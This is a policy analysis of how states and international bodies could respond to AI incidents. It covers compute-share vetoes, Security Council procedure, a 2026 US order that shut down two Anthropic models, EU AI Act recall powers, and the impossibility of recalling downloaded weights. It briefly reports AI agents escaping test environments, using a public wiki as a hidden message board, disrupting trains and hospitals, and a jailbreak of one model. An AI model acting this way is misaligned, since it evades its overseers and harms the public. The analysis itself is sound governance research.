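With its 72% share, the United States can block a response at every threshold in the table. It would lose that veto only if 28% coverage or less were enough. China, with 10%, can block a response only if the threshold is above 90%. Above that level, the two vetoes are equally effective, and each country would need the other's consent.

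The bloc's veto is weaker than it looks because the bloc is made up of many countries. If the United States and China have both joined and the threshold is 85%, the pause needs only three more percentage points. To defeat it, countries with more than 15 of the remaining 18 points would all have to stay out.

All this assumes that a response needs some minimum level of coverage to work. Barrett distinguishes goods that countries either supply or don't, such as the eradication of a disease, from those they can supply in any amount. If every extra point of coverage gives a little more time to repair a flaw, a pause with 28% coverage still helps, and an American refusal makes the response much smaller without blocking it.

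The table also assumes that the country where a chip is located controls it, but American law reaches beyond American territory. If that law gave the United States effective control over 8 of the 18 percentage points held by other countries, the United States would have 80% and could meet the 80% threshold alone. The other countries would fall to 10% and lose their veto at the 85% threshold.

But split control, as at the data centres in Johor, can help a pause. A machine counts as covered once any party able to stop it joins the pause, even if the others object. This also applies when a US company disagrees with its government. If Google paused its quarter of the world's AI compute against Washington's wishes, coverage could rise from 28% to around 50%. That seems unlikely, but Washington can withhold at most 72%, and only if the companies follow its lead.

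Using other estimates of the shares would change the table little. Epoch AI's older count of known clusters puts about 75% in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves 10% for the others. With those shares, the others would lose their veto at 85%, but every other veto would stay the same. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15% of compute, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which leaves the United States 69%. With those shares, the vetoes at all four thresholds would be the same as in the table.

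Treating all compute as equal is harder to defend. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg) finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models in an Epoch AI database. The database covers only selected models, but if a pause applies only to frontier training, the other countries' share of the relevant compute falls from 18% to almost nothing, and so does their ability to block the pause.

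Even the right compute shares may not show whether a pause would work. A pause with 95% coverage leaves 5% of the world's compute free, which at the end of 2025 would have been about a million H100-equivalents. Some useful models also need much less compute than the largest ones. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), thanks to more careful selection of its training data. Matching on several benchmarks doesn't make the two models equal overall, and parameter count is only a rough guide to compute. Still, anyone who wants to prevent a particular capability needs to know whether the largest group outside the pause could develop it, and total coverage doesn't show that.

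Finally, the example assumes that no compute or work moves in response to the pause. Barrett describes how this assumption fails for pollution. Countries that cut their emissions raise costs for their own industry, so production shifts to countries that haven't cut theirs, which he calls trade leakage. With AI, a developer could send its training runs to data centres outside the pause, as far as those centres have room, and chip makers could sell their next shipment there too.

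If every country but China paused and stopped adding chips while China doubled its stock, the share of compute covered by the pause would fall from 90% to 82%, below the 85% threshold. If the United States stayed out instead and doubled its stock, coverage would fall from 28% to 16%. China would probably take longer to double its stock, given Huawei's low output, unless smuggled chips made up the difference. Growth outside the pause therefore makes an American refusal more damaging over time, and it may gradually let a smaller outsider block a response that it couldn't have blocked at the start.

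### What a dominant power can do on its own

The table also shows that a dominant holder can make a response easier. With 72% of compute, the United States can meet any threshold up to 72% by itself. If ten countries each had 10%, none could meet a threshold above 10% alone. At a threshold of 80%, no single country could veto a pause, but eight would have to agree to it, and any three could block it.

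Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a common good to be willing to pay for all of it. Barrett puts the condition as *B*₁ > *C*, where *B*₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most and *C* is the cost. If an incident threatens the United States with $40 billion of harm and withdrawing the model would cost it $30 billion, the United States has reason to act whatever other countries do. Acting alone also avoids the cost of organising a coalition, which Olson expected to rise with the number of members. The US government didn't need a treaty to issue its order on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

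Some scholars even argue that cooperation may depend on a dominant power. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger attributed the severity of the Great Depression partly to a lack of leadership. Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy, and the United States was able to but unwilling. In an AI emergency, a dominant compute holder could lead by closing access to a dangerous model within hours and sharing what it knows, while a coalition of equals would still be negotiating how to divide the costs.

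The political scientist Lloyd Gruber was more wary of this kind of power. He argued that when powerful states can go ahead without the rest, they remove the status quo as an option. Other states may then join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before, because staying out would be worse still. His main examples were the North American Free Trade Agreement and the European Monetary System. If the United States set its own rules for withdrawing any model that runs on American servers, foreign customers would get a fast response on terms they had no part in choosing. A group of countries with a large enough market could similarly make the holder choose between following their rules and losing customers in those countries.

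A dominant power is also most likely to act on problems that affect it. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for American patients, while diseases that mainly affect poor countries got much less attention. Barrett cites a finding that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. An incident that stops trains in a dozen foreign countries but harms nobody in the United States could leave *B*₁ well below *C*, even if the total harm was enormous.

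Even a willing leader tends to do less than would be best for the group. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) used data from NATO and the United Nations to support their argument that the larger members of an alliance pay more than their proportional share, but the alliance as a whole still spends too little. In the experiments reported in *Public goods provision and sanctioning privileged groups*, privileged groups were also relatively ineffective at using penalties to raise everyone's contributions. Participants aimed their punishments less at the worst free riders, and those they punished raised their contributions by less. A holder that shuts down a model and writes the patch by itself may therefore find it hard to get everyone else to install it.

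## Vetoes and refusals in international bodies

In the UN Security Council, the United States has a constitutional veto in Tsebelis's sense. The Council can order measures that every UN member has to carry out, and a vote against from any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) defeats a resolution. This right comes from the settlement of 1945 and doesn't depend on compute. France has it although the whole European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, while Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates wouldn't gain it by hosting more chips.

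### How the Council decides

If the governments whose trains stopped wanted the UN Security Council to order the agent's withdrawal everywhere, they would first need a meeting. Under Article 27(2) of the Charter, procedural decisions like this one need the votes of any nine of the fifteen members, so the United States couldn't keep the incident off the agenda by itself.

Under Article 39, the Council would then have to find that the incident threatens peace before it could impose binding measures. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the questions that remain underdeveloped. It also describes the permanent members as too divided to create a dedicated Council body for AI. It would be hard to argue that nine hours without trains and no injuries met the Article 39 condition, but easier if agents kept shutting down hospitals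 in several countries.

If the UN Security Council agrees to act, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order members to break off economic relations or interrupt communications, and Article 25 obliges them to comply. These measures are too broad for withdrawing one company's software, but the list in Article 41 is not exhaustive, so a resolution could order something narrower.

The veto applies to the finding and to the measures. Under Article 27(3), both need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice a permanent member that abstains doesn't defeat a resolution, so the United States could let one pass without endorsing it. If it votes no, the resolution fails even at fourteen to one. (A resolution can also fail without any veto, if seven members decline to support it.)

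Article 27(3) partly prevents states from voting on their own conduct by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain. But this duty covers only decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, where the Council recommends peaceful settlements of disputes, and under a related provision on regional settlements. It doesn't cover Chapter VII, which contains Articles 39 and 41, so a permanent member may still vote on whether the Council issues an order about its own conduct.

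Even under Chapter VI, a government can easily avoid the duty to abstain by maintaining that the matter is a "situation" rather than a dispute, or that it isn't a party to the dispute. After an AI incident, the host state could argue that a private firm's software did the harm and that the victims' dispute is with the firm. No outside judge routinely settles such questions for the Council. Members have rarely applied the rule since 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israel had abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

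### The Nicaragua judgment

In October 1986, the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance with a judgment against it by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The court had ruled in June that the United States broke international law by arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, and that it had to stop and make reparation. The American government had rejected the court's jurisdiction and, in 1985, withdrawn from the case.

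Article 94 of the Charter lets the winner of such a case turn to the Council if the loser doesn't comply, and Nicaragua did so. On 28 October, eleven members voted for a draft resolution calling for full and immediate compliance. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The duty to abstain was little help to Nicaragua, because Article 94 is outside Chapter VI and so the duty arguably doesn't apply to it.

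Within a week the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its own resolution calling for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. The judgment remained legally binding, but the United States never paid, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case.

The United States therefore blocked enforcement of the judgment but not the judgment itself. Governments harmed by an American AI model could likewise get a ruling they can cite but have no collective means of enforcing it. They might not even get the ruling, since the United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction after the Nicaragua case began, and a new case would need some other legal basis. China could veto enforcement in the same way if the model were Chinese, and so could France if the model came from the Paris company Mistral.

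### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the debate held on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia vetoed an American-backed panel of experts on sanctions over Iran's nuclear facilities. America's lead in compute did not help it overcome the veto. The Assembly could discuss the veto and send the Council a summary of the debate, but it couldn't override the veto.

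The Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950 goes further by letting the Assembly take up a threat to peace and recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting. An emergency session can be called by a majority of all UN members or by any nine Council members, whose vote is procedural and so cannot be vetoed.

The Council used this route in February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw, and Russia ignored the demand. Many governments imposed sanctions on Russia under their own laws, without needing a UN decision.

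After an AI incident, the Assembly could recommend that members stop using a model or share what they know about it. Governments can already do both, but a recommendation would assure each of them that others approve, which could matter to a small country afraid of being singled out for retaliation. It wouldn't oblige the developer or the host state to do anything.

### What states asked for on 23 September 2026

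As far as public accounts show, no state has yet vetoed a resolution about an AI incident. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting that France convened on 23 September as a ministerial-level briefing, and neither its account nor the press reports mention a draft resolution or a vote. The United States refused at that meeting to negotiate global rules, but unlike a veto, this refusal has no legal effect on anyone else.

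MeriTalk reports that Kratsios told the Council his government would not accept any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". (The Trump administration prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) He rejected a pause in development and a global regulator but accepted international dialogue. According to The Indian Express, he wanted the Council to focus on sharing practices that help countries build their own capacity.

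He also told other governments to legislate for their own people, as American representatives would for theirs. Taken literally, that advice allows a foreign regulator to order a model off its own market, though Washington might see it differently if the model were American. He objected to a common authority above the individual states.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, with the UN as the main channel. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai, as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. He rejected exclusive technology blocs and, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, accused "certain major Powers" of using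 monopoly to keep their lead. He wanted technology giants to submit to legal regulation and public oversight. None of these reported remarks commits China to withdrawing a model or handing over a developer's records.

France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. If other members accept that reasoning, it could help settle how Article 39 applies. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the present moment with the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards for safe development and planned to pursue it through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

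The heads of the American AI companies asked for more international control than their own government would accept. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to find ways of verifying what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone. Neither is reported to have proposed giving the Council power to order a model's withdrawal.

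The Council returned to the subject on 24 November in an open debate on technology and conflict. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He can urge states to adopt it but has no vote in the Council.

### The Russian-drafted resolution

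In the same week, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the states that voted for it.

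The thirteen-point resolution warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) presents it mainly as support for two existing UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither report describes a procedure for responding to incidents.

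The published explanation for the Western opposition comes from Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, who is not a neutral source. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* gives technology sharing and development assistance as the main points of resistance, and also links the opposition to the clause on monopolies. Chumakov accused Western states of trying to delay important decisions.

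Objections to wider access probably don't fully explain the opposition to the Russian text. In July 2024, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that also urged wider access for developing countries, and Vedomosti reports that 140 countries supported it. The Russian text may have lost some votes because of its clause on monopolies. It may also have lost votes because of the war in Ukraine, which gives many Western governments a reason to oppose any Russian initiative.

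The full Assembly is due to take up the resolution in December. A committee needs only a simple majority of the states voting for or against, so 79 out of 136 was enough. If the Assembly classed the resolution as an "important question" under Article 18 of the Charter, it would need two-thirds, or 91 of those 136 votes. Economic resolutions don't usually need a two-thirds majority.

Chumakov's complaint about the West suggests that the United States was among the opponents. If so, it had one of the 178 recorded votes, despite having 72% of the world's AI compute. But winning the vote won't give the majority access to American chips or models. An Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so the states that opposed it can carry on as before.

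### Groups that work by consensus

The G7 (a group of wealthy democracies) and the G20 (a larger group that also includes China, India and Russia) don't vote on their joint statements. Leaders negotiate a text, and every member, Italy as much as the United States, can keep a sentence out by refusing to agree to it.

A refusal in these groups is weaker than a Security Council veto because the other members can issue a statement without the objector. Shortly before the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, the United States announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. In their joint statement, the leaders recorded the American position, and the other members declared the agreement irreversible. In November 2025, the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and objected to the adoption of a joint declaration in its absence, but the others adopted one.

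When members of an international body proceed without one that refuses, they lose that member's promise, which may be what they wanted most. An American refusal defeats a G20 statement meant to get the United States to share evidence after incidents. But if the statement is meant to give the other members a common form for incident reports, they can adopt the form without the United States.

In late September, the European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU would pursue an international agreement on AI safety despite American opposition, Mitk.am reports. She said discussions were already taking place in forums such as the G7.

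A consensus rule does more damage in an institution that needs regular decisions to function, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes, with three judges on each case. Appointing a judge requires a consensus, meaning that no member present formally objects. From 2017, the United States objected to every appointment on the grounds that the judges had exceeded their authority. In December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear new appeals.

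Any of the WTO's 164 members at the time had the legal right to object as the United States did. Its economic weight helped the United States hold out against the other members for years, which would have been much harder for a small country.

A country that lost a case could now appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling against it couldn't take effect while the appeal was pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports.

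The European Union, China, Canada and several other members had by then set up a substitute. WTO rules already let the parties to a dispute choose arbitration without anyone else's approval, and in April 2020 these members agreed to use it for appeals among themselves. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The first award under the arrangement came in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the European Union over frozen fries.

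The substitute works well enough for disputes among its members, but it can't hear an appeal in a case against the United States unless the United States agrees. It took four months to set up, and it didn't produce its first award until three years after the old system ended. That would be far too slow for the first week of an AI incident, so a coalition that wants a substitute for a missing institution has to build it beforehand.

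### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for safety protocols, compulsory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They also asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

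The call had 22 signatories at its launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and the other 21 represented 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (two signatories), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No permanent member of the Security Council signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the text is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

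News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stubb would also prefer something like the IAEA, within the UN. But DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN label. Støre thinks the G7 and G20 are more focused.

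Whether an AI agency is tied to the UN affects how its rules can be enforced. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that each state has accepted, and the agency can report a state that breaks its agreement to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. An AI agency on the same model could inspect a data centre only with the host state's agreement, and if it reported a breach by the United States or China, that country could veto any Security Council action in response. A body outside the UN could leave enforcement to its members, but it would have authority only over the countries that joined.

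The body would also cover at most about 18% of the world's AI compute, even if every country except the United States and China joined and put all the chips on its territory under the body's rules. Members could still share incident reports or set a common test for models sold in their markets, but they would have far too little compute for a pause in frontier training.

### Signing up the firms

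A coalition can also get commitments from American firms without going through the US government. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or xAI.

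Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the roughly 1.7 million its figures show for all of China. The declaration therefore covers much more compute than its list of governments suggests, at least on paper.

The developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers models still being tested, which foreign regulators have no direct way to stop. But the text includes no rule on who may demand a shutdown and no penalty for a firm that refuses. All the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents, but they promise only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

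American law would still bind the American signatories. If the US government prohibited OpenAI from giving its records to a foreign investigator, the declaration would give the company no legal defence for handing them over. The declaration is most useful when the government has no strong view about an incident or is content to leave the matter to the company.

A treaty would give the coalition firmer commitments, but only from the states that agreed to it. Those states could then use their own laws to regulate companies that operate or sell in their territory, including American ones.

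| What the coalition wants to control | Can it do so without the United States? |
|---|---|
| Its members' own conduct, such as sharing incident reports | Yes, by treaty |
| Sales and use of an American model in member countries | Yes, through each member's law |
| Data centres in member countries, including American-owned ones | Yes, through each member's law |
| Servers and unreleased models in the United States | Only if the firm cooperates and American law allows it |
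| Copies of downloaded weights | Only those within its members' reach |
| Decisions of the US government | No |

The third row could become more important if the planned campus in Abu Dhabi reaches its full size. The United Arab Emirates signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and as the host country it could admit the new body's inspectors. But the campus would depend on American export licences for its chips.

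## Recalls and who can take a model out of use

While a model's weights are private, its developer and the developer's cloud partners can shut it down worldwide, either by choice or because the host state orders them to. The developer can also refuse customers in one market, or the authorities there can forbid companies to use the model, but it stays available elsewhere. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can take the model out of use everywhere.

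### The American order of June 2026

The best test so far of a host state's power over a model came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide in a single evening. Anthropic had launched them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group of customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

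Anthropic received the order on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm, Washington time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export-control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

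The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone and announced this the same day. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The permission also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining restrictions about 18 days after the original order.

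#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government did not publish its letter, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most accounts trace the order to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was involved in the company's contacts with officials about it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. He said the government hoped Anthropic would fix it so that Fable 5 could return to general release as soon as possible.

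Another explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this account has only one source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

Anthropic thought the evidence was far too weak to justify a recall. As it understood the jailbreak, a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do work of the same standard. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted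 a transparent process set out in statute.

The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But Hoefer reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak, and that a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the letter or the full test results.

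#### Can the government treat access to a model as an export?

Export law mostly deals with things that move from one party to another, such as a chip or a file. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5, and foreign customers received only the model's answers. The government relied at least partly on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both parties are in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers it debatable whether existing law extends this far.

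Hoefer mainly objects that the government has published no standard for deciding which models to restrict. The government could restrict only models that give an adversary something other models don't already offer. Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 would then be a strong defence. The point would be irrelevant if the government instead restricted any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. This second approach is easier to administer and lets the government act before a capability spreads, but it would cover far more products and put most leading models at risk of restriction.

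These doubts did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before arguing. It might have gone to court instead, as it had earlier in the year, when it won an order blocking a government ban on federal agencies using its technology. But a developer that sues would normally have to obey the shutdown order in the meantime, unless a judge suspended it, and even a short shutdown is enough for most emergencies.

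#### Would Washington do the same for other governments?

The June case shows that the American government can get a model withdrawn worldwide within hours, without a treaty and despite the developer's objections. It is much weaker evidence that the government would do this for another country. American officials acted on their own security concern, which an American company had brought to them, and they chose when to restore access. No public account suggests that foreign governments asked for the order, and American institutions were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The European Commission responded that the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

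If a dozen governments asked for a recall after their trains stopped, a similar letter from the Commerce Department could take the model out of use, but officials might not write one. Sacks's account suggests that the administration regarded a few weeks without Fable 5 as a loss to keep as small as possible, even though it saw a threat to American security at the time.

The next order of this kind may not cause a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic had to cut off Americans only because it couldn't check nationality. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review which foreign nationals can reach restricted models, directly or through other software. As such checks improve, a developer could comply with an identically worded order by cutting off only foreigners. The model would keep running for American users, including any whose agents cause harm abroad.

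### What the European Commission can do by itself

The European Commission doesn't need American consent to act on a model sold in the EU. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains. Three articles of the AI Act matter most for a recall:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. It has to give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
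- Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access. It can use this power if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk.
- Under Article 93, it can request safety measures or a recall.

A "request" under Article 93 is firmer than it sounds, because a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

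The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set dealt with safety and the other with copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about twenty companies the others. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. (Mondaq, which carries briefings by law firms, puts the copyright group at more than 30.)

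On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

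The Commission then sent another round of questions, this time only to OpenAI and Anthropic, on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that formal investigations were possible.

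The Commission's independent scientific advisers contributed to the questions, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. Neither that account nor the earlier reports mention an order to restrict a model, so in nearly four months the Commission appears to have used only the mildest of the three articles.

The Commission can go further. A structured dialogue with the developer is optional under Article 93, so the Commission could legally decide faster than this. But it has to show why a measure is necessary, and that takes evidence and people. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. It is also unclear whether a recall would have helped in these cases, since many of the agents involved came from tests rather than products on sale.

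### An order to withdraw one model from the EU

Suppose the rail company's agent runs on a model hosted in a Texas data centre. After the stoppages spread to several European countries, the Commission asks the developer to withdraw that model from the EU, and the developer agrees.

The developer closes its European accounts and rejects requests from European internet addresses. Its cloud partners stop offering the model to European customers. The dispatchers immediately lose the agent, and thousands of businesses lose the model from their own software, where some may not know it is used. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for hidden connections of this kind in sales tools, coding software and automated workflows. Companies that have prepared can switch to another model within hours, while the rest may have to suspend a service.

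The weights stay on the same machines in Texas, and customers in the United States and Japan keep using the model. The chips that served Europe are free for other customers. A European bank's New York office can probably still use the model, and some people in Europe will evade the block by disguising their location.

The protection this gives depends on the harm. If the agent malfunctions when dispatchers use it, removing it from European control rooms prevents nearly all further damage in Europe. But if criminals are using the model to break into hospitals, they can work from a country where it is still on sale and continue to attack hospitals in Europe.

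Withdrawing a model from the EU would cost companies on both sides of the Atlantic. Suppose the developer earns $10 billion a year from the model, a fifth of it in the EU, and customers who provide three-quarters of that EU revenue accept one of its older models at the same price. A year's withdrawal would then cost the developer $500 million, or less if it can rent out the spare capacity. If 5,000 European companies each spend $100,000 on adapting their software, they also lose $500 million in total. These invented figures illustrate why the Commission might hesitate to order a withdrawal even when it has the legal power. The US government would lose little except some tax revenue and exports.

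If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, and national regulators can act against European businesses within their jurisdiction that keep using the model. Many of these businesses have staff and property in the EU and will obey. The withdrawal would be slower and less complete than with the developer's help, but the dispatchers would still stop using the agent.

A refusal by the US government matters even less than one by the developer. To stop the withdrawal directly, the government would have to force a private company to keep serving customers the company was willing to drop, and European regulators could still forbid those customers to use the model. The government could more plausibly threaten the EU, but that would deter the withdrawal rather than block it.

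### Why a market recall misses a model under test

A model that its developer is still testing has no customers to cut off, and the AI Act may not cover it at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic as raising this doubt. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers quoted in the coverage think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

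The Commission takes a broader view. One of its officials said that it won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reports the remark, expects the companies to contest this reading. The reading is also awkward, because the Act would begin to apply only after the escape, when the safety measures that might have prevented it should already have been in place.

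Winning that argument would help the Commission get information. It could also ask for safer test environments under Article 93, and in August it asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. But the developer would have to make any changes on its own machines, and European officials would depend on the developer for evidence that the changes worked.

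The victims may still be in Europe. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The wiki's operator could lock the agents out, but shutting them down was up to OpenAI or the US government. After the attack on Hugging Face, American lawmakers proposed requiring developers to include a mechanism for suspending or shutting down their models, according to Tech Policy Press. Such a law would make an American order easier to carry out, but it would not give foreign regulators the right to demand one.

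The developer also has to know that something is wrong. Virkkunen said companies sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing. If the developer doesn't know, even a willing host state can't order a shutdown in time.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on a public forum that let anyone download them. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but the model stayed in circulation.

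Even a much larger model can be copied quickly. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. If 10,000 people have downloaded the file and 99% of them obey an order to delete it, a hundred copies remain, and any of their owners can publish the model again. Some people will also have altered the model and renamed it, so investigators may not recognise it.

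American export rules have an entry for model weights, but the Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce it. Reddie notes that published weights have escaped such controls because nobody can contain them after release. Neither the United States nor a small country like Malta could recall Kimi K3, the Chinese model released in July. Moonshot AI and the Chinese government couldn't either.

Governments can still make a downloaded model harder to use. They can have websites remove it and can forbid companies to build it into products, which would probably keep it out of most rail companies and hospitals. Cloud companies can refuse to run it. American cooperation would be valuable here, since American companies own most of the compute needed to serve a model widely. If those companies or their government refused, the model would be more widely available, but the refusal wouldn't block a recall,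 because recovering every copy was already impossible.

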